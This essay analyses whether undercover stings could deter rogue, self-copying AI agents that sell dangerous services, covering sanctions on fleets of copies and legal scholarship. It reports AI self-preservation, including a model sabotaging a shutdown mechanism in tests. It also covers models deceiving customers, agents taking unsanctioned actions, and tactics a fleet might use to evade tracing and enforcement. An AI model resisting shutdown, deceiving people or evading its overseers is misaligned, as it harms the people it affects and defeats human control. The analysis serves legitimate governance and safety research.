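Stings work best among new clients who use channels the defender knows about. A client who has already bought from the seller, or whom another client has vouched for, is much harder to imitate. Zaitseva makes a similar point about nuclear material. A serious buyer would probably be a terrorist organisation or a state with a secret weapons programme. Such buyers typically already have links to criminal networks through deals in drugs or conventional weapons, so they would have little reason to deal with a stranger at a market in St Petersburg.

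Suppose two of the three genuine clients each year reach the seller through private referrals, and the third uses an open channel along with all 27 stings. The sting share is still 90% overall, but it is 96% in the open channel and zero among the referrals. The seller can therefore refuse every stranger and still serve two-thirds of the genuine clients. Police can sometimes get a referral by recruiting someone the seller already trusts, as they did with the drug dealer in the Nunez case. That takes longer than messaging an advertised address, and a defender can't easily do it 27 times a year.

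Strangers in anonymous markets have reasons to distrust one another even without stings. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio studied online chat channels where criminals traded stolen identities and hacking services. They argue that these were "lemon markets", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and so won't pay full price for a good one. Honest sellers then leave, which makes the average product even worse. In the chat channels, the bad products came from "rippers", who cheated other criminals.

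A client looking for a rogue AI agent would have the same problem, since the one on offer might be a fraud. An AI seller may also find it harder to gain trust than a human one. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) reports that buyers on darknet drug markets warn each other about sites that look AI-generated, because they take this as a sign of poor security. TRM Labs has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and its evidence is about drug-selling websites rather than AI agents selling services.

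This distrust can strengthen the effect of stings. Suppose a client would pay a reliable seller $100,000 in advance, but thinks half the sellers are frauds who will keep the money. A risk-neutral client would pay at most $50,000. For a seller with $900,000 to lose, that lower price reduces the break-even sting share from 10.6% to 5%. If the client insists on paying only after the work is done, the seller also loses the protection of a deposit, which matters most to a seller with little to lose. Some genuine clients might not approach a stranger at all, which would raise the sting share without any extra stings.

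But distrust also gives sellers and clients a reason to deal only with people they know. If genuine clients move to private referrals and the defender stays in the open channel, the sting share in that channel could approach 100% while the trade continues through referrals.

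## What is a sanction to a seller that can be copied?

In the earlier examples, one seller had $900,000 to lose and another had $500. Both could be running the same model on the same kind of server. They differ in who bears the loss when a defender shuts down one instance.

Suppose an instance expects to earn $100,000 a year for nine years and cares only about money it earns itself. Shutting it down costs it $900,000, ignoring discounting. Now suppose the instance belongs to a fleet and would be just as satisfied if another instance earned the money. The fleet starts a new copy for $500, and the copy earns the $900,000 instead, so the same shutdown costs the fleet only $500. These figures are invented, as are all the others for AI sellers in this section.

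### Punishing whatever holds the goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the people who own AI agents can't watch every decision, so the law will sometimes have to penalise the agents themselves, for instance by confiscating their funds. A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if it gets in the way of the agent's own goals. The law therefore has to sort millions of running instances into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. They call this "thick" identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a responsible human, which is little help against a rogue AI agent because no human is in charge of it.

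They use imaginary identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the problem. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna or sending her to ethics lessons has no effect on Betty. To deter Betty, the law has to treat the twins as separate people and punish the one who misbehaved.

But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done, so that Betty stays free to pursue their goals. She may also give Betty all her savings so they can't be seized. Arbel and colleagues write that in this case the law has to treat the twins as a single agent and punish both whenever either misbehaves.

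Unlike the court in this story, a defender running a sting knows which instance took the contract, because it was the client. It can therefore punish the right one, which is enough if the copies are indifferent to one another. If they share goals, punishing one isn't enough, because the caught instance is like Anna and the others carry on like Betty.

Whether copies share their goals depends partly on whether those goals are "indexical", meaning that the agent has to achieve them itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Arbel and colleagues imagine one instance of Anthropic's Claude that wants all its copies to jointly help their users, and another that wants to do the helping itself. The first could safely share its money with an exact copy, but the second couldn't, because its copy would want to spend the money on its own efforts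 to help.

Different instructions can also divide copies. In another of their examples, one instance has to book a user a flight to Istanbul and another has to book the same user a flight to Copenhagen. The two might be content with either trip, or might compete for the money to pay for theirs. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) go further and claim that copying an AI system can produce copies that are adversaries, but they only sketch a proof. So two sellers running the same model aren't necessarily a fleet, and instances of different models could work towards the same goal.

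A defender would find it hard to tell these cases apart. Arbel and colleagues point out that nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights, and that two instances may behave alike while having different goals. So a defender who catches one instance may not know whether it has removed a whole seller or a tiny part of one.

### Taking resources instead

Arbel and colleagues try to get around this problem by targeting resources. Any agent with goals needs resources such as money and energy to achieve them, and an AI agent needs computing power to run at all. They call this the resource constraint thesis. It requires only that the agent recognise it will achieve less with fewer resources, not that it fear punishment or care about its own existence. They compare stolen weights sitting in a folder to DNA in a test tube, since the weights can't do anything until someone provides a computer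 to run them.

This helps a defender, because taking money hurts whoever was going to spend it, whether that was one instance or a thousand. Arbel and colleagues also count permissions, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery, as resources. An account that has passed a bank's identity checks would qualify too, and might be harder to replace than the money in it.

However, the thesis shows only that every agent has something to lose, not that a defender can reach it or that the loss would exceed the fee for a contract. A fleet with $5 million needs resources as much as a fleet with $5,000, but losing $500 would hardly affect the richer fleet.

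Arbel and colleagues propose putting the resources where courts can reach them, in an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a registered company that people own and AI agents run. The company would hold the money and the computing power, and all its actions would carry a secure digital certificate. An agent holding the company's master key would have a strong reason to share it only with agents that had the same goals, since others could spend the money on something else. Companies whose agents shared the key carelessly would run out of money. Each surviving company would be controlled by something like a fleet, which a court could penalise by fining the company, without having to count the fleet's members.

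A rogue seller would not register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, partly because some customers, such as buyers of illegal goods, also want anonymity. A client who wants help with mass killing is an extreme example. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that do business with the public, and require companies to check it. But people acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an AI seller that could pass as a person might avoid the system.

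Compulsory registration could still help a defender indirectly. If most cloud companies and payment firms refused to deal with unregistered agents, a rogue seller would have to pay more to replace anything it lost.

The argument about keys also seems to apply to sellers that never register. Instances that share a cryptocurrency wallet trust one another not to empty it, which suggests that they have the same goals. If so, seizing the wallet would penalise the fleet, even though no law recognises the fleet as a unit.

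### What a defender can take, and what it costs to replace

The instance itself is probably the easiest thing to replace. The fleet needs a server, a copy of the weights and instructions for the new instance, and the Palisade Research experiment suggests that the copying can be quick. The fleet's other losses depend on its backups. Arbel and colleagues note that a copy can include only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. The fleet loses any unfinished work and whatever the instance had learned about its clients unless it has a complete and recent backup, which lets the new instance continue almost where the old one stopped.

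Cutting off a server also costs the fleet any rent it has paid in advance, and stops every other instance on the machine. If another server is available, the whole loss might be no more than $500. If not, the fleet also loses what the server would have earned until it finds a replacement. At $2,000 a week, a four-week search for a new host would cost $8,000. The search could take longer if the hosting company warned its competitors about the customer.

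Seizing wallets and accounts costs the fleet whatever was in them, which may not be much. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the human version of this problem. An offender is judgment-proof if they can't pay everything they owe. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose everything either way. He shows that if the law makes people pay for every accident regardless of how careful they were, those with few enough assets will take no care to prevent accidents.

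The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where people who take proper care owe nothing. Proper care then removes all liability instead of only making an accident less likely, so some people take it even though they couldn't pay for the full harm. A sting that penalises only sellers who accept the contract has the same advantage, since a seller can avoid the penalty by refusing. But a $500 sanction is still too small to deter a seller offered a $100,000 fee.

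*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes the judgment-proof offender from the "disappearing defendant", whom the authorities fail to catch. A copyable seller could be both, because the caught instance can't pay and the rest of the fleet has disappeared. The two problems need different remedies. A larger fine can make up for a lower chance of catching the offender, but only if the offender can afford it. A seller with $20,000 in its wallet loses $20,000 whether the fine is $50,000 or $100,000.

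Shavell discusses several remedies for people who can't pay, and most of them don't fit a rogue AI agent. The law can require people to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance before they do something dangerous, but a rogue seller would ignore both requirements. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such rules may exclude some people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. He also considers criminal penalties, notably prison, which can deter people who have no money to lose, but prison has no obvious equivalent for a fleet that can replace any member for $500.

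His most promising remedy here is to make other parties liable. This works to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control the offender's actions. A cloud company has plenty of assets and can switch off a server. If the law made it pay for harm done by rogue customers it hadn't checked, it would have a reason to look for them. But it could control only its own machines, so a fleet of copies spread over ten hosts would still be running on the other nine.

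### The price of a new name

A defender can also destroy a seller's trading identity by telling the seller's clients that it has been compromised. This does little damage if the seller can choose another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studies this situation on the early internet, where people could shed a bad reputation by registering again.

Friedman and Resnick found that a new name can put its user at a disadvantage even if it is free to register. People can't tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has come back, so they treat all newcomers badly until they have earned some trust. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". Among strangers who traded playing cards online, for example, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send one back. An established name is valuable for the same reason. One eBay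 seller who had made a mistake sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Anyone can change their name for free between rounds. Players with a good record cooperate with each other, but they sometimes cheat newcomers, who are expected to accept it.

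Friedman and Resnick calculate that in a large group where few people leave each round and mistakes are rare, newcomers must be cheated about half the time to keep everyone else honest. A cheated newcomer receives −1 instead of 1, so a player who starts over under a new name loses 2 × ½ = 1 on average. An established player gains the same amount by cheating a cooperative partner, receiving 2 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick also prove that when people make occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement in a large group can produce much more cooperation than this one.

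The cost of a new name therefore depends on how much sellers could gain by cheating their clients, not on how much harm their work does to everyone else. If a seller could make $30,000 by cheating a client and changing its name, clients would want newcomers to give up about $30,000 before trusting them, perhaps by accepting $3,000 less on each of their first ten contracts. A new seller might also have to work without a deposit for a while. This matters to a seller with little else to lose, because a large deposit can protect it from stings altogether.

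A fleet can't easily move its reputation to a new name, because it would have to tell clients that the old and new names belong to the same seller, and one of those clients might be a defender. But if the defender keeps the sting secret, clients will go on trusting the old name, and another instance can use it. The defender therefore has to give up some secrecy to make the loss of reputation part of the sanction.

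One way to raise the price of a name is to charge an entry fee for each new identity. Friedman and Resnick show that if some people are much richer than others, a fee large enough to deter the rich will exclude the poor. For example, a hosting company that demanded a $5,000 deposit from every new customer would lose many honest ones, while a fleet with $5 million could easily pay it.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks each person's real identity and issues one pseudonym per person for each market, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't link the pseudonym to the person. People can still trade under ordinary names, but nobody trusts those names. If a seller could get only one trusted pseudonym, losing it would be a severe sanction. But the system depends on each person having one real identity, and a rogue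 AI agent has none. It would have to borrow or steal people's identities, which might still be much harder than inventing a name. Criminal markets would also need an intermediary that everyone trusted and the police couldn't take over.

### Recognising the model

A more ambitious sanction would affect every copy at once. If a defender obtained the seller's weights, it could give hosting companies a way to recognise them, and the companies could refuse to run that model. The fleet would then have to switch to a different model or alter its weights enough to avoid recognition, and it is unclear how large a change that would take. If a few hours of extra training were enough, the fleet could replace its weights almost as easily as it replaces an instance.

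Switching models could hurt the fleet much more, because the new model might be worse at the work and might not have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI agents will resist changes to their goals because they expect such changes to set back their current ones. A fleet with this concern might treat the loss of its model as very serious even if it could download an equally capable one for free.

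To enforce this sanction, hosting companies would have to inspect what their customers were running, and customers with trade secrets would object. If the seller used a popular open-weight model, blocking that model would also shut out thousands of legitimate users. The sanction is most plausible for a model that few others have, such as one that had escaped from its developer.

Blocking a model also works better against a fleet than against copies with separate interests. Suppose 100 unrelated sellers run the same unusual model, and hosts will block it if any one of them is caught. A seller that refuses a dangerous contract gives up the whole fee but still loses its servers if one of the other 99 accepts a sting, so each has a reason to leave the caution to others. A fleet doesn't have this problem because it counts the losses of all its instances together.

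### Adding up the sanction

For a seller that belongs to a fleet, these losses can be combined into one sum:

S = replacement + assets + lost identity + c × L

Replacement is the cost of a new instance on a new server. Assets are what the defender seizes, and lost identity is the cost of building a new name. L is what the rest of the fleet would lose if the defender found it, including its other servers, wallets and names, and c is the chance that the defender can trace the rest of the fleet from the caught instance. The sum assumes that the defender can't recognise the seller's weights. If a sting also made them recognisable, the cost of replacing them would be part of L.

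Suppose replacement costs $500, the wallet holds $20,000 and a new identity costs $30,000. The fleet would lose $500,000 if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 10%. Then:

S = $500 + $20,000 + $30,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $100,500

For the usual $100,000 contract with $5,000 of work and no deposit, the break-even sting share is $95,000 divided by $200,500, or about 47%. If investigators never trace the seller to the fleet, S falls to $50,500 and the break-even share rises to 63%. The table shows how the result changes with c.

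| Chance that the trail reaches the fleet (c) | Sanction (S) | Break-even sting share (q*) | Stings per ten genuine clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,500 | 63% | 17 |
| 10% | $100,500 | 47% | 9 |
| 50% | $300,500 | 24% | 3 |
| 100% | $550,500 | 15% | 2 |

A defender who always finds the rest of the fleet needs about a tenth as many stings as one who never does. In the example with a 10% chance, exposure makes up $50,000 of the $100,500 sanction. Another $20,000 is in the wallet, which the defender must find and be able to seize. So about 70% of the sanction depends on what the defender learns from the sting, and shutting down the instance contributes less than 1%.

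For a copyable seller, most of a sting's deterrent threat comes from the information it gathers. Nunez faced a different situation, because the judge could send him to prison for ten years without learning anything about his suppliers or other customers.

The seller bases its decision on its own estimate of c, so a defender who is good at tracing but has never shown it might face sellers who assume that c is close to zero. The fleet also has some control over c and L. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to hide who is responsible for an action, much as people do by setting up subsidiaries of subsidiaries. If a fleet divided itself into ten isolated groups, so that exposing one revealed nothing about the others, L would fall from $500,000 to $50,000 and the break-even share would rise from 47% to 61%. However, the groups would then be unable to share wallets, reputations or spare servers.

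### The fleet's view

A fleet that takes many contracts should expect to meet a sting eventually. If 5% of its clients are stings, the chance that 50 clients are all genuine is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. So a fleet that accepts 50 contracts has a 92% chance of meeting at least one sting.

Despite that risk, the fleet could still profit by accepting all 50 contracts. On average, 47.5 of the 50 clients are genuine, and at $100,000 each they pay $4.75 million. If a single sting always exposes the fleet, and exposure costs it X, the expected cost is 0.923X, so accepting every contract is profitable unless X is more than about $5.1 million. This ignores the cost of the work, which would lower the threshold to about $4.9 million, and assumes that the fleet can still complete its other contracts after exposure.

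The answer is very different for a single contract. The fleet has a 95% chance of earning $100,000 and a 5% chance of losing X, so it should refuse if X is more than $1.9 million. A fleet with $3 million to lose should therefore refuse one contract but accept 50. The defender can expose the fleet only once, so stings after the first add little to its loss, while each genuine client still pays the full fee.

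The amount a fleet must have at stake to be deterred keeps rising with the number of contracts. A fleet that took 200 would almost certainly meet a sting, and would need about $19 million at stake. For a large fleet, exposure has to cost roughly as much as all the contracts bring in. A bigger fleet probably has more to lose, but its losses may not grow as fast as its income.

The result also depends on how quickly the defender acts, because a defender who can stop the fleet before it finishes its other work needs a much smaller threat. Suppose the fleet takes its contracts one at a time, and the first sting puts it out of business. It then completes only about 17.5 genuine contracts on average, out of a possible 50, and the amount it must have at stake falls back to $1.9 million. That amount stays the same however many contracts the fleet had planned to take, because each new contract risks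 the same loss as the first.

If a sting leads back to the fleet only 10% of the time, the chance of exposure over 50 contracts falls from 92% to 22%. With the contracts running at once, exposure would have to cost the fleet about $21 million to deter it, but the fleet in the previous example had only $500,000 at stake. The fleet would also meet 2.5 stings on average and lose $50,500 in servers, money and names each time. That is about $126,000 in total, which is small compared with its $4.75 million in fees.

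### An instance that values its own survival

All of this assumes that a caught instance doesn't mind being replaced. If it does mind, the price of a new copy is a poor measure of what it loses. People would still mind dying if someone invented a cheap way to duplicate them. The same could be true of an instance with indexical goals, because a copy that achieved the same things would not achieve them for the original instance.

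Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. o3 resisted less when the researchers told it to let the machine be turned off than when they told it to let itself be turned off, though other models didn't show this effect. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

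Arbel and colleagues think the last result suggests that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. That would support the view that copying makes a sanction smaller, because being shut down seems to matter less when other copies exist. But the models also resisted when nobody had told them they were the only copy, so the existence of copies may not remove the loss entirely. The warning also told the models both that they were the only copy and that they would never run again, and either could have caused the change. These tests are far from showing that a seller would turn down $100,000 to protect itself. Whether AI agents respond to penalties at all is a separate question.

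Even a limited concern for survival could greatly lower the break-even sting share. Suppose an instance shares the fleet's goals but also values its own continuation as much as $800,000 for the fleet. Adding this to the earlier $100,500 gives a sanction of about $900,000, and the break-even share falls from 47% to 9.5%. If the instance values its continuation at only $80,000, the share is still 34%.

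What counts as survival would depend on what the instance identifies with. If it identifies with its weights, it survives as long as another copy does. If it identifies with its memories, a backup might be enough, and a defender would have to destroy the backup as well. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of retired models, which is partly meant to reduce the models' resistance to shutdown. The promise will have this effect only if the agent wants to preserve its weights.

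A fleet could also get around a cautious instance by giving the contract to another one. Suppose ten instances each have an 80% chance of refusing, and decide independently. The chance that all ten refuse is only 11%, so the client will probably find a seller. Exact copies with the same instructions would be more likely to make the same decision, so the chance that all ten refuse could be close to 80%. The effect of self-concern on the market therefore depends on how much the copies vary.

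Whether a sanction deters a fleet also depends on which instance makes the decisions. In current AI systems, one instance often divides up a task and assigns the parts to worker instances. If a fleet worked this way, the instance that accepted the contract might not be the one that dealt with the client and got caught. The worker's fear of being shut down would then deter the fleet only if the worker could refuse the job, or if the instance in charge cared what happened to the worker.

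## Would AI sellers respond to the risk of being caught?

A potential loss of $900,000 deters a seller only if the seller notices the risk, compares it with the fee and acts on the comparison. People often fail at one of these steps, and an AI model might fail at different ones. Legal scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to threaten an AI system. The experiments described below are only indirect evidence of how AI sellers would respond, because none of them asked a model to choose between clients who might be part of a sting. As before, the figures for AI sellers are invented.

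### Sanctions as prices

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, make the most direct case that deterrence can work. Their main example is a trading agent, told to maximise profit, that works out for itself that manipulating the market is profitable. No human intended the manipulation or could reasonably have foreseen it, and the agent can't respond to moral reasons, so criminal law has nobody to blame. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore set blame aside and ask whether a penalty would change what the agent does.

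The economic model of crime assumes a calculating offender, and critics have long objected that real offenders have poor information and don't weigh gains and losses rationally. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that this objection fails for an agent built to predict the results of its actions and choose the one with the highest expected utility, which they call a *machina economica*. The prospect of a sanction lowers an action's expected utility, so it could deter such an agent even if the agent isn't conscious and doesn't understand that manipulation is wrong.

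In their worked example, manipulation is worth 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, while honest trading is worth 2. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected value of manipulation is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates. A sanction of 100 units lowers this to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 units would be enough at that detection rate. With a sanction of 100, the chance of detection could fall to about 8% before the agent would manipulate again.

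This argument might not apply to a rogue AI seller. The agent in the example has a utility function that reflects its user's interests, so a fine on the user counts as a loss to the agent. A rogue seller has no user, and current language models don't come with a utility function that anyone can read or edit. Nerantzi and Sartor also distinguish agents that reason about goals from "reflex" agents, which follow fixed rules without considering the results. A reflex seller that accepted every job above a certain price would keep doing so however many stings there were. A seller that has to price its work and pay its rent would presumably do some planning, but it might not take the police into account.

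### Reasons for doubt

Kolt (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025) points out that rewards and penalties traditionally work through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Developers could perhaps build in some self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own wealth would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

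This is a strong objection to fining an agent that books flights for its owner, but a much weaker one to fining a rogue seller, which takes contracts because it needs money for something, even if only for servers. Arbel and colleagues' argument about resources, described earlier, leads to the same conclusion.

Kolt's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, especially when a task falls outside their training. A seller could want to keep its money and still forget the last sting, misjudge the client or get the arithmetic wrong. A larger penalty wouldn't prevent these mistakes, although a seller that made them would probably be easier to catch.

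Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at or affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful rogue AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they write that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour. They think an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share the incentives this requires. They argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

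Their claim about incentives is hard to reconcile with the word "self-preserving", since an agent that tries to preserve itself has something to lose. Their claim about replication is stronger, and fits the earlier finding that copying can reduce the sanction S to almost nothing. But they are describing an AI that no longer depends on anyone else. An agent that still needs income from clients to pay for its servers is more vulnerable, so deterrence might work on a rogue AI agent until it becomes more self-sufficient.

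Generous and colleagues also worry that developers train AI models on public discussions of how to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary our war plans. But this training also has an advantage for stings, because they can't deter a seller that has no information about them. A model trained on text about undercover police already has the information that some clients may be fake.

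Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that punishing an AI could deter, but they reject doing so because it would require radical changes to the law and could cause conceptual confusion and lead to AI systems gaining rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with broader civil liability. They also introduced the term "hard AI crime", which Nerantzi and Sartor later adopted, for cases in which a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person is culpable.

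Abbott and Sarch open with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. Nothing in Abbott and Sarch's account suggests that the program weighed the risk of seizure. If it couldn't weigh that risk, no threat to the program would have stopped it, though a threat to the artist might have.

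A rogue AI agent doesn't have an artist behind it, so Abbott and Sarch's alternatives could still apply to the developer whose model escaped or the company that rents it a server, but not to the seller. Their objections to punishment are mostly about what courts would have to do, and a defender can close a false account or take down a server without convicting anyone. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out stings. They concede that punishment could deter in theory, but that claim needs evidence.

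### Experiments with penalties

If players fear punishment, they should behave differently once others can punish them. Economists test this with public-goods games, in which each player chooses how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. When punishment is available, humans contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round, but language models of several sizes contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less.

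This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because the models punished the wrong players. Some targeted the most conspicuous contributor from the first round. A player who expects punishment for contributing has no reason to contribute more. Likewise, a seller would have no reason to refuse a sale if the defender shut down sellers that refused its stings. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how the models would have responded to penalties that fell only on players who kept their tokens.

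Language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) did much better in a similar game. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, contributed 18.71 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for humans in an earlier experiment. But humans handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models' ratios ranged from zero to 0.88. The paper raises the possibility that the models don't understand deterrence and simply prefer pleasant interactions. However, a model that is reluctant to punish others might still respond to a threat to itself.

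According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free-riders who benefited from the pot without contributing their share. This is closer to how an agent calculating its own interest would behave. If the pattern holds more generally, more capable sellers might fit Nerantzi and Sartor's theory better than simpler ones, in which case they would be greedier but also easier to deter.

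Other results suggest that models can respond inconsistently to incentives. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten shouldn't change how a risk-neutral player behaves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The researchers multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. The models' total penalties were consistently higher at the 0.1 setting than at the other two, which gave broadly similar results. The paper contradicts itself on whether 0.1 means low or high penalties, so it isn't clear which way the effect ran. The models also often reversed their behaviour when the game switched from English to Vietnamese. A defender who set the sting share to deter an English-speaking seller might find that it didn't work in another language.

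Of these experiments, the one in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) most closely resembles a real market. AI merchants could make false claims to customers, and complaints could damage their reputations. Because honest merchants also attract some complaints, the penalty began only when a merchant's complaint rate exceeded the rate expected from honest trading by a certain margin. A dishonest merchant could therefore lie occasionally without being penalized.

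The most it can lie follows from a short calculation. Let f be the fraction of its claims that are false, p₁ the chance that a false claim brings a complaint, p₀ the chance that an honest one does, and m the margin:

- The merchant's complaint rate is f × p₁ + (1 − f) × p₀.
- The penalty starts at p₀ × (1 + m).
- Setting these equal and solving for f gives f = m × p₀ / (p₁ − p₀).

For example, suppose 5% of honest claims bring complaints and the margin is 50%. If 90% of false claims bring complaints, the merchant can lie 2.9% of the time. If only 30% do, it can lie 10% of the time. A merchant that calculated perfectly would therefore lie more as detection got worse. In the paper's own calculations for such a merchant, the harm to customers rose from 0.023 to 0.088 when the detection rate fell to 30%.

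An actual language model was less precise. When researchers told it to lie as much as it could without penalty, it lied between 47% and 77% of the time and its reputation collapsed. The model could have avoided the penalty, but it couldn't judge how much it could lie. This supports Kolt's point about competence. A seller like this might accept contracts even when the share of stings is well above its break-even level, and a defender would then catch it without having deterred it.

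### From developers' models to rogue ones

A rogue agent could run the same open-weight Llama model that researchers have tested, so these experiments have some bearing on how it would behave. But it might have different instructions or extra training. It also wouldn't be a typical copy, because it would have escaped, found servers and started a business, taking risks that most copies presumably wouldn't take. The stakes differ too, since the tokens in these games are worthless once the experiment ends, while a seller that loses its wallet can't pay next month's server rent.

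Researchers could also easily mistake a refusal for deterrence, because developers train their models to refuse requests for help with mass killing. If a model refuses 98% of such contracts both when there are no stings and when half the clients are stings, the stings have had no effect and the refusals come from its training. Only sellers that have lost this training need deterring, and they may behave quite differently from the model that the developer tested.

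Some models in the 2026 incidents showed restraint without being threatened. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic repeated one of its tests with added signs that an attack was unauthorised, its Claude Opus 4.7 model attacked significantly less often. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. These models were responding to information about what was allowed, which might have little effect on an agent that had already escaped.

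According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, none of these incidents shows classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because it expects a penalty. The agents compared options and changed tactics, but the consequences fell on developers, testing partners and victims rather than on the agents themselves. So we can't conclude that the agents ignored penalties, because they faced hardly any.

### Changing the offence instead of stopping

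Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Lemieux and Abouzeid take the idea from Bruce Jacobs's 1996 study of crack dealers. An AI seller might respond to stings by taking ten contracts a year instead of 50, or by working only for clients it already knows. An 80% reduction would be a great success against most crimes, but with mass killing it would matter far more which ten contracts were left.

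Lemieux and Abouzeid find the closest parallel in training experiments, where penalising visible signs of misconduct made the signs rarer while the misconduct continued. They warn that Nerantzi and Sartor's approach could have the same result if training penalties were the only sanction. They call this an analogy and don't claim that AI training and human fear of punishment work the same way.

A sting also differs from training, which adjusts a model's weights after each mistake. Shutting down an instance leaves the weights unchanged, so the rest of the fleet can change its behaviour only if it receives and keeps a record of what happened. A seller that kept no records might keep offending in the same way.

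Restrictive deterrence makes the results of stings hard to interpret. Suppose 80% of a defender's stings used to end with a seller accepting the contract, and now only 10% do. Sellers may have become more cautious with everyone and be refusing genuine clients too. Or they may be refusing more strangers while serving clients with a referral as before. The defender sees only its own approaches, so it needs other evidence about the market to tell which has happened.

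Lemieux and Abouzeid trust controls more than threats. They find that theories about opportunities and safeguards fit the 2026 incidents better than theories about an offender's motives or feelings. Their remedies include isolating agents properly, monitoring them and checking the identities behind new accounts. Some of these would be possible only while the developer still controlled the agent. But identity checks on people who rent servers would hinder a rogue seller whether or not it feared getting caught.

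### The least cautious seller

A client who gets turned down can try another seller. Suppose there are 100 sellers, and stings have a 95% chance of deterring each one. If the sellers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average five will accept, and a client who keeps asking is almost certain to find one. Even with only 14 sellers, the chance that all refuse is below half. To have a 95% chance that all 100 refuse, the defender would need about a 99.95% chance of deterring each one.

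The sting share therefore has to be high enough to deter the least cautious seller, not just the average one. Suppose 99 sellers each have $900,000 to lose and one has $500. For the usual $100,000 contract with no deposit, the break-even sting share is 9.5% for the 99 and 94.5% for the last seller. If half of all clients are stings, the 99 should refuse, and a genuine client will hire the last seller. One sting for every nine genuine clients is enough to deter the 99, but deterring all 100 would take more than 17 stings per genuine client.

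*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a loosely parallel experiment in which four AI agents shared a limited resource, such as a fishery. When all four ran on GPT-4.1-mini and cooperated, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in every run. When the researchers made one of the four uncooperative, the resource ran out in every run, after about five rounds on average. This shows how little three cooperative agents can do about an uncooperative fourth, but not how often bad behaviour would arise, because the researchers programmed it.

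Real models also vary in how readily they take unsanctioned actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in UK AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35. Even a single model's behavior can vary with its instructions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging game where players could get captured. With no assigned personality, the model played more cautiously than humans. With assigned personalities, it ventured further forward than humans and got captured more often. Half of those personalities were risk-seeking, which may explain much of the difference, but a prompt could still be enough to make a cautious seller reckless.

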